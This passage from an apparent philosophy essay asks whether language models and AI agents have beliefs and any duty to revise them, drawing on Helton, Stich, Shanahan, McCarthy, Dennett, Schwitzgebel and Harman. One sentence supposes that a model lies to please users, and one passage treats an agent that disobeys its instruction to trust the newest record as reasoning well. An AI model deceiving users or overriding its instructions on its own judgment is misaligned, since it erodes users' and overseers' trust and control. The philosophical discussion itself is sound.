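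But a person's other mental states don't excuse a failure to revise a belief. As long as a juror detests the defendant, they may be unable to stop believing he is guilty, but they still ought to. Helton gives the same answer to Sharon Ryan, who denies that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs. In Ryan's example, someone is so fond of a friend that they can't accept overwhelming evidence that she stole from them, but they ought to accept it. Helton replies that affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or a skill, and that the person would presumably accept the evidence if the affection faded. If they still couldn't, Helton thinks they would have no obligation to.

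The reply depends on a clear distinction between mechanisms and mental states, but Helton draws it only by example. A lifelong habit of trusting friends over police reports could count as either.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to forming beliefs

One could argue in parallel that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence, and therefore can. But Eric Mandelbaum has argued that people automatically believe any idea they entertain, with or without evidence. If he is right, and people therefore can't form beliefs on the evidence, the parallel argument implies that nobody has any beliefs. Helton thinks any theory with this result must be wrong, and concludes that people have no obligation to form their beliefs on good evidence.

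In a commentary on an earlier version of Helton's argument, Neil Van Leeuwen questions whether we can infer that people are able to revise their beliefs from the claim that they ought to. He gives the example of a dog whose owners say she ought to come when called. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that she can come. But this doesn't settle whether she can hear them, since they may be wrong about what she ought to do. Helton replies that the argument also has support from psychology. Psychologists have found that people can revise a wide range of their views, and Helton would give up the theory if they had found the opposite.

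This answer works better for people than for machines. Everyone agrees that people have many beliefs, so a theory of belief has to fit what people can do. There is no similar agreement about chatbots, so someone who insists that a chatbot ought to revise its answer can't infer that it is able to. They have to test it, as they would test the dog.

### Beliefs combine with other beliefs

Helton's condition concerns how a state responds to evidence. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, looks at how a state combines with others in reasoning. Most English speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, but can't say how they know. Some state in their minds presumably stores information about English grammar. Stich calls states like this "subdoxastic", meaning that they help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

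Suppose a woman's mind stores a rule of grammar, $r$, and she comes to believe that if $r$ is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not available as a premise. If she believed $r$, perhaps after reading about it in a textbook, she probably would. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any other. This requirement is much weaker than closure. Stich accepts that people miss many consequences of their beliefs and make some invalid inferences.

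Stich's second mark of belief, that people can usually report what they believe, doesn't settle every case. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men saw two nearly identical photographs of a girl and found her more attractive in the one where Hess had enlarged her pupils, without knowing why. Some might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, but Stich is reluctant to say that they already believed the pupils were larger, because they couldn't use the information elsewhere. For example, a man who noticed that her earlobes were also larger would not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

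Gilbert Harman held that only beliefs can take part in inference. Because he also held that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina, he counted even that stimulation as a belief. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. The grammar example is also open to dispute. *Believing in language* argues that ordinary speakers believe the generalisations of linguistic theory, although they would sincerely deny it. If so, a state can be a belief even when it is cut off from most of a person's reasoning, and what a language model has learned about grammar can't be ruled out as belief on that ground.

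### People who can't change their minds

In one of Helton's examples, Sheryl has learned from excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this view, though her mind otherwise works normally. Flyers announce that the market has moved to Sundays, and her friends keep telling her so, but she still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. She can report her view and draws many inferences from it, so it passes both of Stich's tests, but by Helton's account it isn't a belief.

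Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Helton replies that each feature that gives this impression can occur without belief. A man may sincerely insist that his husband is faithful when, deep down, he believes the opposite. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence. A geometry student who supposes that some triangle has four sides, to refute the idea, can draw the same inferences from that supposition as she could from a belief. Helton therefore denies that free combination is sufficient for belief, while accepting that it may be necessary.

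Helton says that whether Sheryl believes the market is the day after Thursday seems to depend on whether she believes it is on Fridays, which is the point at issue. This makes it hard to distinguish Sheryl from the student by saying that Sheryl believes her conclusions while the student only supposes hers.

Helton also argues that the three features, even together, are not enough for belief. In the novel *Uncle Vampire*, a teenager, Carolyn, says that her uncle is a vampire, and she acts and reasons accordingly. She eventually tells a therapist that he has been molesting her. Helton thinks that she believed this all along and that the belief kept the fantasy going. If the fantasy were also a belief, this would be a very strange way for one belief to support another. The comparison with Sheryl is weak because Carolyn's fantasy covers up another belief about her uncle. Sheryl has no other opinion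 about market day, and if her view is a pretence, she never drops it.

Someone who thinks that belief aims at truth could say that Sheryl has a defective belief, which she can no longer correct. They could keep "ought" implies "can" and give up the first premise in her case, so that she believes but has no obligation to revise. This seems more plausible than denying that she believes what she says, acts on and reasons from. A weaker condition on belief may be easier to defend. In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini allows that many beliefs behave irrationally but holds that every belief is at least minimally rational.

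Psychiatric delusions are the best-known real examples of states that resist evidence. Gregory Currie and his collaborators, whose view Wilkinson (2014) discusses, hold that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. On Helton's test, a patient's dismissal of contrary evidence does not establish this, because something may be blocking the patient's ability to revise. Van Leeuwen suggests post-traumatic stress as another example. A person may go on registering danger long after learning that it has passed, and be frustrated that more evidence doesn't help. Such a person disowns the fear, unlike Sheryl, who never disowns her view about the market.

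In his commentary, the philosopher Michael Bishop objects that Helton's condition attributes different beliefs to people who behave the same way. A gambler bets on two claims he believes. He also sees that they imply a third claim and bets on that, though it is too complicated for him to revise. His quicker sister, who could revise it, copies all his bets. Under Helton's condition, she believes all three claims, while he believes the first two and merely accepts the third. The condition therefore allows a person to recognise a consequence of their beliefs, stake money on it, and still not believe it.

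Helton concedes that beliefs guide action because they are acceptances, a wider class that includes views their holders can't revise, and not because they are beliefs. Bishop replies, half in jest, that this is an argument for doing without beliefs altogether. The concession also means that engineers could explain everything an artificial agent does without deciding whether it has beliefs. Whether the agent has an obligation to change its mind would still depend on whether it has beliefs.

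### Databases and logic-based reasoners

Helton's earlier version applies the condition to machines and extraterrestrials as well as people. What a machine can do depends on its own mechanisms, and different things may prevent it from revising. The revision must also be rational, meaning that it responds to evidence, goes in the right direction and happens in the right way. If a man reads that the government has captured an alien, falls off his chair in shock and loses his disbelief in aliens because he hits his head, he has not revised it rationally. Nor would it be rational revision if a disk failure erased the library's rule from the database.

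If an administrator reads the notice and corrects the database, the administrator has done the revising. A database could also update itself. Suppose one field records whether the library is open on Monday by copying the latest report on the library's website. When the notice appears there, the field changes from "shut" to "open" without anyone's help, which Sheryl can't do. But the field would change just as readily if the website had a misprint, and the rule and the date stay unchanged because the database doesn't combine its records.

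McCarthy's advice taker does much better on Stich's test, because it can combine any sentence it holds with any other as premises. But if it can only add sentences, it fails Helton's test, because no evidence will make it withdraw one. A truth maintenance program can supply the ability to withdraw sentences, because it records the reasons for them. The combined system could withdraw "shut on Monday" on learning that the rule has an exception, and then use the corrected sentence in any inference. Most people would hesitate to say that such a program has beliefs. Helton can agree with them, since both requirements are only necessary conditions for belief.

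### Language models and evidence from the world

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2024), who works on artificial intelligence and philosophy at Imperial College London, applies a similar requirement to language models. He argues that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. When someone asks a "bare-bones" language model, with no other software around it, which country is south of Rwanda and it returns "Burundi", it has really answered a question about the statistics of text. The model contains geographical knowledge only in the way an encyclopedia does.

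The model's answers do respond to evidence, which is an obvious objection to this view. Given the rule and the date, it will probably predict that the library is shut on Monday, and with the notice added, that the library is open. But a bare model with fixed weights is a mathematical function from text to probabilities, and a function doesn't change when it gives different outputs for different inputs.

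A chatbot is more than this function, because it also has the transcript of the conversation. Reading the notice changes the chatbot's state, and that change can affect its later answers. Helton doesn't say how long a revision has to last. A man with severe amnesia can change his mind about Monday and forget by the evening. So if the chatbot's view about the library depends on the transcript as well as the weights, it can be revised even though the weights never change.

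If the view is stored only in the weights, the model cannot revise it, and the next conversation will start from the old view. Developers could retrain the model, but that does not give the model the ability to revise, just as a surgeon's skill in repairing the lesion does not give Sheryl that ability. Hofweber and colleagues likewise deny that editing a model is a rational change. Helton's distinction between mechanisms and mental states is also hard to apply here, since the same weights hold what the model has learned about libraries and its skill at weighing evidence.

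Even a change within the conversation may not be a change of belief, because the chatbot could be treating the notice as a supposition, like the geometry student. To test this, a user could paste the real notice into one conversation and an obvious joke version into another. The chatbot is going along with the text if it says the library is open in both cases, or if it changes its answer because the user sounds annoyed.

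By Stich's test, some states of a model can count as beliefs while others do not. A chatbot that writes grammatical English must have learned rules of grammar in some form, and it has probably also learned from textbooks how linguists state some of them. It may be able to use the textbook statement of $r$ to reason about Chomsky, while the state that shapes its own sentences plays no part in that reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can generally use the facts it learned in training as premises.

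Shanahan accepts that adding to the model can weaken the case against belief. A system that consults Wikipedia has some access to an external reality and could be expected to "change its mind", so the word "belief" becomes "a little less misleading". Feedback could weaken the case further. Shanahan imagines a system that makes guesses about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then fine-tunes its language model not to repeat the false ones, so that the evidence would change the weights. Most of the image systems Shanahan had in mind relied instead on frozen statistics, and one of them might report a dog because it had detected a kennel.

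Shanahan is also cautious because people learn language by living among other speakers in a shared world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a reply to critics, Shanahan explains that the argument concerns when people can use the word "belief" without caveats, and was never meant to prove that such systems can't have beliefs. The word applies most naturally to someone who goes over to a pot, looks in to see whether it is full, and acts on what they find. A simple chatbot can't do this, but a robot with a camera can, and a software agent that opens a file to see whether it is empty does something quite similar. An agent can therefore meet the demand for updating without having learned to talk as a child does.

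### An agent that rewrites its own memory

Suppose an agent has the rule and the date in its memory, finds the notice on the library's website, and replaces the rule with "closes on most public holidays". The agent makes the change with means it already has, and the change carries over to later conversations. Of the four systems, this one meets Helton's condition most clearly, provided the agent weighs the evidence. If it just keeps the newest entry, it meets the condition no better than the database field that copies misprints.

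An agent that fails to revise an entry may still be able to revise it. It may never have retrieved the old rule while planning for Monday. If it would have corrected the rule on seeing the two together, then poor retrieval kept it from using that ability, as padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking, and the entry can still be a belief.

What the agent learned in training is harder to revise. Suppose the model's weights strongly favour Friday for the farmers' market, and the agent has saved a note that the market has moved to Sunday. The agent plans for Sunday while the note is in its prompt, but goes back to planning for Friday when retrieval misses the note. Sheryl would be in much the same position if she relied on a notebook to get to the market on the right day but never changed her mind about which day it was.

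Developers can also give an agent instructions that it can't edit. If the instructions say that the library is shut on Monday, the agent may still be able to conclude that they are out of date and plan accordingly. If it can't, then by Helton's argument it doesn't believe that the library is shut and has no obligation to revise. The developers may then have exempted it from the obligation just by locking the text, though people inconvenienced by the error could still complain to them.

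## The view that belief involves no obligations

Helton assumes that believers ought to revise their beliefs when good evidence goes against them. Several accounts of belief describe what it is to believe something, and explain why believers usually draw conclusions and avoid contradictions, without assuming any such obligation. If one of these accounts is complete, a machine could believe the rule, the date and the notice and have no duty to reconcile them, and the same might be true of people.

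### Beliefs for thermostats

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that even a thermostat has beliefs. McCarthy's example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credits it with one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and it need not understand what "too cold" means.

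McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He considers ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve. Talking about beliefs helped the household list possible faults to check, and a false belief would have been just another fault to repair.

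The philosopher John Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. He had objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats has lost the distinction it was meant to explain. This is a good objection to a theory that gives beliefs to almost any device that regulates something. But Searle's complaint is that thermostats have no minds, and a theory could exclude thermostats without mentioning obligations.

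McCarthy's tests are more demanding for complicated machines. Let $B(s,p)$ mean that a machine believes $p$ when it is in state $s$. McCarthy lists what makes one choice of $B$ better than another, rather than defining $B$ directly. The beliefs that $B$ ascribes should include obvious consequences of some of the others, change in reasonable ways, and be as consistent as possible. They should explain what the machine does, given its goals. $B$ should also ascribe no more beliefs than necessary, which is why stones have none. A machine believes $p$ if every reasonably good choice of $B$ ascribes that belief to it.

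McCarthy calls these tests "criteria for criticizing an ascription". They resemble norms of closure, revision and consistency, but they apply to the person describing the machine. An engineer whose description makes a machine's beliefs hopelessly muddled should look for a better description, though McCarthy accepts that the best description of a machine or a person will sometimes include inconsistent beliefs.

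### Rationality as a tool for prediction and interpretation

Daniel Dennett gives rationality a similar role. His "intentional stance" is a method of prediction in which the predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can often predict its reply by looking for the best move. In Dennett's method, "should" expresses what the predictor assumes about the system. If the computer misses the best move, the prediction was wrong, but the computer hasn't violated any obligation.

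Dennett's view need not imply that thermostats have full beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that, for interpretationists like Dennett, a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. List still expects many people to think the view makes agency depend too much on the interpreter.

One answer is to specify the interpreter. Hedden (2015), in *Believing and Acting*, describes an ideal interpreter who knows everything about a person's behaviour and surroundings and looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain what the person does. The person believes whatever this interpreter would say they believe. If two attributions are equally good, there is no fact about which is right.

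Suppose Ana carries an overdue book to the library on Monday morning, which suggests she believes it is open. But at breakfast she repeated the rule about when it closes and the day's date, which suggests she believes it is shut. If she looks surprised to find the door locked, that supports the first explanation. An interpreter has to weigh her actions, evidence and emotions. Since nobody is perfectly rational, the interpreter also has to judge how irrational each attribution would make her. Hedden's interpreter therefore needs a standard of rationality to compare explanations of Ana, but the theory doesn't say that Ana has a duty to meet it.

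Donald Davidson holds that a creature must be rational to have beliefs at all. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to work out what the speaker believes and what the words mean at the same time, and can only start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. If a stranger says a certain word whenever the library door is open and then walks in to borrow books, translating the word as "shut" would be perverse, because it would give the stranger a false belief every time. If no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely coherent, Davidson thinks there is no reason to say that it has any. He also thinks that nobody can decide whether to accept the basic principles of rationality, because anyone able to decide something already has them. This suggests that accepting them is not an obligation, since people don't usually have duties to do what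 they can't help doing.

Hedden nevertheless uses interpretationism to defend obligations. People control their actions, which help determine what they believe, so they have some control over their beliefs. That may be enough for claims about what they ought to believe to make sense. Interpretationism is therefore compatible with obligations, though it can explain what beliefs are without appealing to them.

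### Schwitzgebel's belief and belief*

Another account does not require an interpreter. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever is going on deeper in the brain. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, and to feel revolted at the sight of them. These dispositions allow exceptions, since someone who believes the dungarees are hideous might still wear them to put off a suitor.

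Since some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, Schwitzgebel thinks that a machine without consciousness would be an in-between case at best. He doesn't expect people to agree on which machines are conscious, so he defines a substitute, "belief*", which requires only the dispositions to behave and reason. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently says P when someone asks about it;
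- it often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- it commonly draws conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

This list includes closure, consistency and revision, but as descriptions of what the model usually does. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked out that the atomic number must be 27, said that this was iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Cobalt is right, but Schwitzgebel denies that the model had a belief* about this. He is more willing to say that models believe* that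 Paris is the capital of France, because their answers about that are stable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example illustrates the test better than it shows what machines can do.

Schwitzgebel expects that once robots are common, people will say they "believe" things, without the asterisk. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes to the old drawer and asks who moved them, people will naturally say that it believed the pills were still there.

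### What a contradiction does to a belief

On all these accounts, contradictions make it less accurate to say that a system has a belief. Suppose a library's electronic door checks a table of public holidays and a list of special notices. On Monday the table requires it to stay locked and a notice requires it to open, so the bolt slides back and forth all morning. A caretaker who used to say that the door "thought" it was a holiday will now say that the two lists are sending conflicting signals. It is now less accurate to say that the door has a belief about Monday, but the door hasn't broken any rule. Similarly, someone who goes to parties one week and avoids everyone the next hasn't broken any rule, but it is less accurate to call them an extravert.

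People are harder to describe in this way. If Ana accepts the rule, the date and the notice, most people would say that she believes all three and is being irrational. The accounts can allow this because a description only has to fit her well enough, and she is coherent about almost everything else. On these accounts, calling her irrational means that she departs from the pattern we usually use to make sense of her.

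But Ana is making a mistake, and a friend who tells her that her three beliefs can't all be true thinks she ought to correct it. The friend isn't complaining that Ana is hard to make sense of. Someone who knows her muddle well may predict perfectly that she will warn the neighbours that the library is shut for the holiday and then set off with her own books. An account on which belief involves no obligations has to explain the friend's criticism or show that it has no basis.

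### Whether belief or its content brings norms with it

The friend might be relying on a norm that belongs to the content of Ana's beliefs, meaning what she believes about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes two ways this could work. Either norms follow from a state's having a certain content, or the state has that content because certain norms are in force. Glüer and Wikforss (2009) reject both in *Against Content Normativity*.

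Defenders of this view deny that norms follow from content, though they accept that every content has conditions under which it is correct. For example, "The library is open on Monday" is correct if and only if the library is open on Monday. But "correct" here need only mean "true", which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. As with the imagined head chef, someone can have a thought with that content and make no mistake if it is false.

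The norm would therefore have to come from belief itself, as Hofweber and colleagues think it does. Glüer and Wikforss object that a norm of truth can't guide anyone. To apply "believe that the library is open only if it is open", Ana would first have to settle whether it is open, and by then she would already have a belief about it.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen defends the truth norm in *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010). He argues that Glüer and Wikforss confuse the norm's condition, that the library is open, with the state of mind needed to apply it. He adds that the norm can't be empty, because it conflicts with other norms that plainly guide people, such as a norm to believe whatever is pleasant. This conflict shows that the truth norm has content, but it doesn't explain how Ana could check a belief against the truth except by forming another belief.

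A consistency norm doesn't have this difficulty. Ana can see that the rule, the date and the notice can't all be true without knowing which is false, and she can then check the calendar. Even if Glüer and Wikforss are right that the truth norm gives no guidance, their argument doesn't apply to the consistency norm, which is the one her friend most likely has in mind.

Defenders of this view raise a dilemma for the other view, that norms give states their content. Suppose Ana's belief is about libraries because she follows certain rules in using the idea of a library. If she has to understand a rule to follow it, then she needs another state with content, which depends on further rules, and so on without end. If she doesn't, then saying that she follows rules adds nothing to saying that she behaves in regular ways. Brandom recognises the regress and answers that the most basic norms exist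 in how people correct one another before anyone states them. Whether this answer escapes the dilemma depends on whether correcting people is more than another regularity in behaviour.

Combining Davidson's account with obligations also raises a difficulty. Glüer and Wikforss, quoted by Manuel García-Carpintero, say that states that "are internally related cannot stand in normative relations". If a state must be coherent to be a belief, then an incoherent state isn't a belief at all, so it can't be a belief that has broken a norm. Laurier raises a similar problem for Brandom's commitments. The objection is weaker if beliefs need only be coherent on the whole. Ana can then have incoherent beliefs about Monday, and it remains possible that she ought not to.

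In a separate paper, Glüer and Wikforss suggest identifying belief by its full functional role, including in theoretical reasoning as well as in action. That would exclude McCarthy's thermostat, which doesn't reason, but it wouldn't place believers under any obligation.

### Kolodny's doubt about coherence

Niko Kolodny accepts that some people are irrational because their attitudes don't fit together. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), he asks whether they have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose the librarian has confirmed the notice by telephone, and Ana makes her beliefs consistent by dismissing the notice. She is now coherent, but she has given up the belief she had the best evidence for. Her reasons for believing anything about Monday come from the evidence, and it is hard to see what further reason coherence provides.

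Kolodny also explains why coherence seems to matter. If Ana thinks she has conclusive evidence that the library is shut, it will seem to her that she ought to believe it is. A friend who points out that she hasn't drawn this conclusion is reminding her of reasons she thinks she has, though they may be bad.

Following the evidence usually keeps a person's beliefs consistent without a separate consistency norm, since evidence can't strongly support both a proposition and its negation. It does so less reliably for larger sets of propositions. The rule, the date and the notice can't all be true, but any two of them can, so the evidence could make each two-thirds likely. Someone who believed whatever was more likely than not would then believe all three, and if Kolodny is right, it is unclear what reason they would have to give up any of them.

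Kolodny doubts that people have reason to be coherent as such, but he does not go as far as saying that belief involves no obligations, because he leaves people with reasons to follow their evidence. An artificial agent with beliefs might likewise have a duty not to ignore evidence, even if it has no duty to be consistent as such.

### Recent arguments that AI systems have beliefs

Philosophers have recently applied accounts of this kind to AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written backstory. A program records the agent's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream", and a language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met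 every resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do at the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with sentences in its memory stream. These sentences can be true or false, they help cause the agent's actions, and common-sense explanations that appeal to belief and desire largely work for the agent. These are the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for a theory that treats beliefs as inner representations. The party planning would also meet Dennett's standard, because little connects the conversations without the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs according to almost every theory they consider, the main exceptions being theories that require consciousness.

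Their evidence is stronger for the agent as a whole than for each stored sentence. A sentence that the program never retrieves doesn't affect what the agent does. So if the rule, the date and the notice were stored but never retrieved together, they would be much like the records in the library database.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more cautious. They use studies of activity inside networks to argue that language models represent the world, but they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, which they look for in behaviour. In bargaining games, one version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had played the recipient. Coding agents divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and Goldstein and Levinstein call the models' sensitivity to wording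 potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile inconsistent answers with belief. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different answers. On the second suggestion, the model's answers vary because it sometimes lies, which is compatible with its having beliefs. In either case, they treat inconsistency as evidence about whether there are beliefs, much as Schwitzgebel does.

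They also note that, on Helton's argument, facts stored in a model's weights might guide action and inference without being subject to rational obligations. Helton would not count these stored facts as beliefs, but someone who accepts Dennett's account could, if treating them as beliefs explained the model's behaviour well enough.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They insist that they are not saying what belief consists in. They treat the answers as evidence of belief, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence of murder even though he could be innocent. Williams would reject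 the step from knowledge to belief, since he allows that a machine can know when an aircraft leaves without believing it.

Critics point out that models make strange mistakes. Asked about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, ChatGPT gave the usual series of crossings even when the boat was big enough for everything at once. Cappelen and Dever reply that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up too, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who expects perfect coherence from a believer. But adults also tell eight-year-olds that they shouldn't contradict themselves, and expect them to learn. If models have beliefs as children do, anyone who denies that models are obliged to correct theirs has to explain the difference.

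### Whether a machine's "ought" belongs to its designers

One explanation is that any standard a machine fails to meet belongs to the people who made it. A calculator that shows 13 for 7 + 5 is faulty because its makers meant it to add. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argues that the machine's behaviour alone could never settle this. He defines a function called "quus":

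$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A calculator that shows 5 for 68 and 57 is broken if its designer wanted it to add, but not if its designer wanted it to compute quus. Inspecting the mechanism doesn't settle whether it is broken, because although a slipping gear is normally a fault, the designer could have intended it to slip. McCarthy makes a related point about a thermostat with cut wires. People can still say that it knows the room is too cold, because they describe it as a broken control system, not just a collection of parts.

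Suppose an artificial agent accepts the notice but keeps asserting the rule and the date. This would be a bug if a company had built the agent to plan journeys, but not if a theatre had wanted a muddled librarian for a comedy. The output is the same in both cases, so on this view the "ought" comes from what the agent's makers wanted. Training doesn't change this if its purpose is also whatever the developers intended.

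Kripke's argument, however, is mainly about people. If someone who has never added a number as large as 57 says that 68 and 57 make 125, Kripke's sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, given what she meant by "plus" in the past. Her past answers fit quus equally well. Her dispositions don't help, because she is also disposed to make mistakes, and something has to determine which of her answers are mistakes. People have no designer whose intentions could settle the matter, so if only behaviour and mechanism could settle it, human obligations would have less support than the calculator's specification.

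A philosopher could accept this and say that people have no obligations about their beliefs either. That position is consistent, but arguing for it is odd, because someone who does so presumably thinks that readers who accept the premises ought to accept the conclusion. The philosopher could answer that they are only predicting that readers will accept it, but that would be a strange reply to a reader who accepted the premises but not the conclusion.

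Anyone who thinks human beliefs do involve obligations has to explain where those obligations come from. Levi would say that believers undertake them. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as appealing to a community that checks how its members use words, which is close to Brandom's view. Neither answer appeals to biology, so a machine could in principle have such obligations too.

It also doesn't matter much that a machine's standards began with its designers. Children get their standards for arithmetic from teachers, but a child may later find a mistake in the teacher's own working, and then the standard no longer belongs only to the teacher. A calculator can't do this, but an artificial agent might. Suppose an agent is instructed to trust the newest record, but it keeps an older one because the newest is obviously a misprint. It has malfunctioned by its specification, yet it has reasoned well. A defender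 of the designers' "ought" can say that people are only applying their own standards to the agent, as they do when they call a map accurate. But if the agent really kept the older record because the evidence favoured it, then unlike the map, it used the standard itself.

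## How much of what follows a finite agent ought to accept

Under the closure norm, believers ought to accept everything that follows from their beliefs, but even a single belief implies infinitely many sentences. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known case against the norm in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) and in the book *Change in View* (1986). Harman thinks people confuse logic, the study of what implies what, with reasoning, a way of changing one's view. People who reason well drop old beliefs as well as add new ones.

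### Harman's objections

Harman's point that people may do better to give up a belief than to accept what follows from it counts directly against closure. Suppose Ana has worked out from the rule and the date that the library is shut, but when she phones, a librarian answers and says the reading room is packed. Closure would oblige her to keep believing that the library is shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a related objection from John Broome. Every proposition implies itself, so the closure norm implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, including beliefs they formed for no good reason.

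A norm of believing everything that follows from one's beliefs would also clutter the mind. A man who believes that he is wearing blue socks would have to believe that he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and likewise for any other claim put after the "or". The objection applies to explicit beliefs, which take up room in a finite mind, and not to the endless obvious consequences that people believe only implicitly.

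Other consequences are impossible for a finite agent to derive. The axioms of arithmetic might imply a surprising theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to believe the theorem just because they believe the axioms. Consistency can be as hard to achieve as closure. Skovgaard Olsen's *Logical Omniscience and Acknowledged vs. Consequential Commitments* quotes an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. Before Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, any sensible person would have believed that no such curve could exist, even though this belief contradicted mathematics that people already accepted.

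Harman thinks people should sometimes tolerate a contradiction they know about. Someone who meets a paradox and can't see which premise to reject may do best to leave the contradiction unresolved and avoid drawing further conclusions from it.

Implication still matters to reasoning. Harman's principle is that if a person's beliefs immediately imply P, this "can be a reason to believe P". This is much weaker than closure because it covers only immediate implications, and other reasons can outweigh the one it gives.

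Jane Friedman turned Harman's remark about clutter into a strict norm that nobody may believe a proposition if settling the matter serves none of their interests. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, reply with the case of someone who believes that it will rain and that, if it does, the neighbour will take an umbrella to work. This person has no interest in whether the neighbour will take an umbrella, but the question happens to cross their mind. It is hard to see what would be wrong with answering it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues conclude that clutter limits which questions people should ask, but that once a question has come up, people may answer it as the evidence supports. This doesn't rescue closure, which would require people to answer endless questions they had no reason to ask.

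Rasmussen (2026), in *An Informationally Novel Sense of Triviality for Harman's Clutter Principle*, defends Harman differently, judging whether a consequence is trivial by how much new information it provides. But if information means ruling out possible worlds, no consequence of a person's beliefs adds any, because those beliefs already rule out every world in which it is false. Rasmussen's defence therefore needs a finer measure of information, one that allows a hard theorem to be new to someone who accepts the axioms.

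### The preface and the lottery

Shoaibi's scientist, who believes every claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake, is a case of the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. Suppose the book makes 100 claims, that each is 99% likely to be true, and that they are independent of one another. The probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

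If a book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false, even though the author has excellent evidence for every claim. (With 69 such claims, the chance that all are true is already just under half.) The 100 claims together imply that the whole book is true, so closure would oblige the author to believe that it is. Consistency would oblige her either to withdraw a claim she has no new reason to doubt or to stop believing that she has made a mistake. Levi's believer is in a worse position than most authors, because she is certain of each claim and so has to be certain of all 100 together. She could never honestly admit in the preface that a mistake is likely.

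The lottery paradox is similar. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If that is enough for belief, a person can believe of every ticket that it will lose. These beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows to be false. Harman, in a selection from *Thought*, treats this as an objection to counting everything with a probability above 0.99 as believed, since we don't normally suppose that people who understand a lottery have inconsistent beliefs about it. They can say only that each ticket will probably lose. The author can't easily do the same, because people who would say only "probably" of every well-researched claim would have few beliefs left.

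Field's response is to apply logic to credences. If premises $A_1,\dots,A_n$ imply a conclusion $C$, then a person's credences ought to satisfy

$$cr(C)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}cr(A_i)-(n-1)$$

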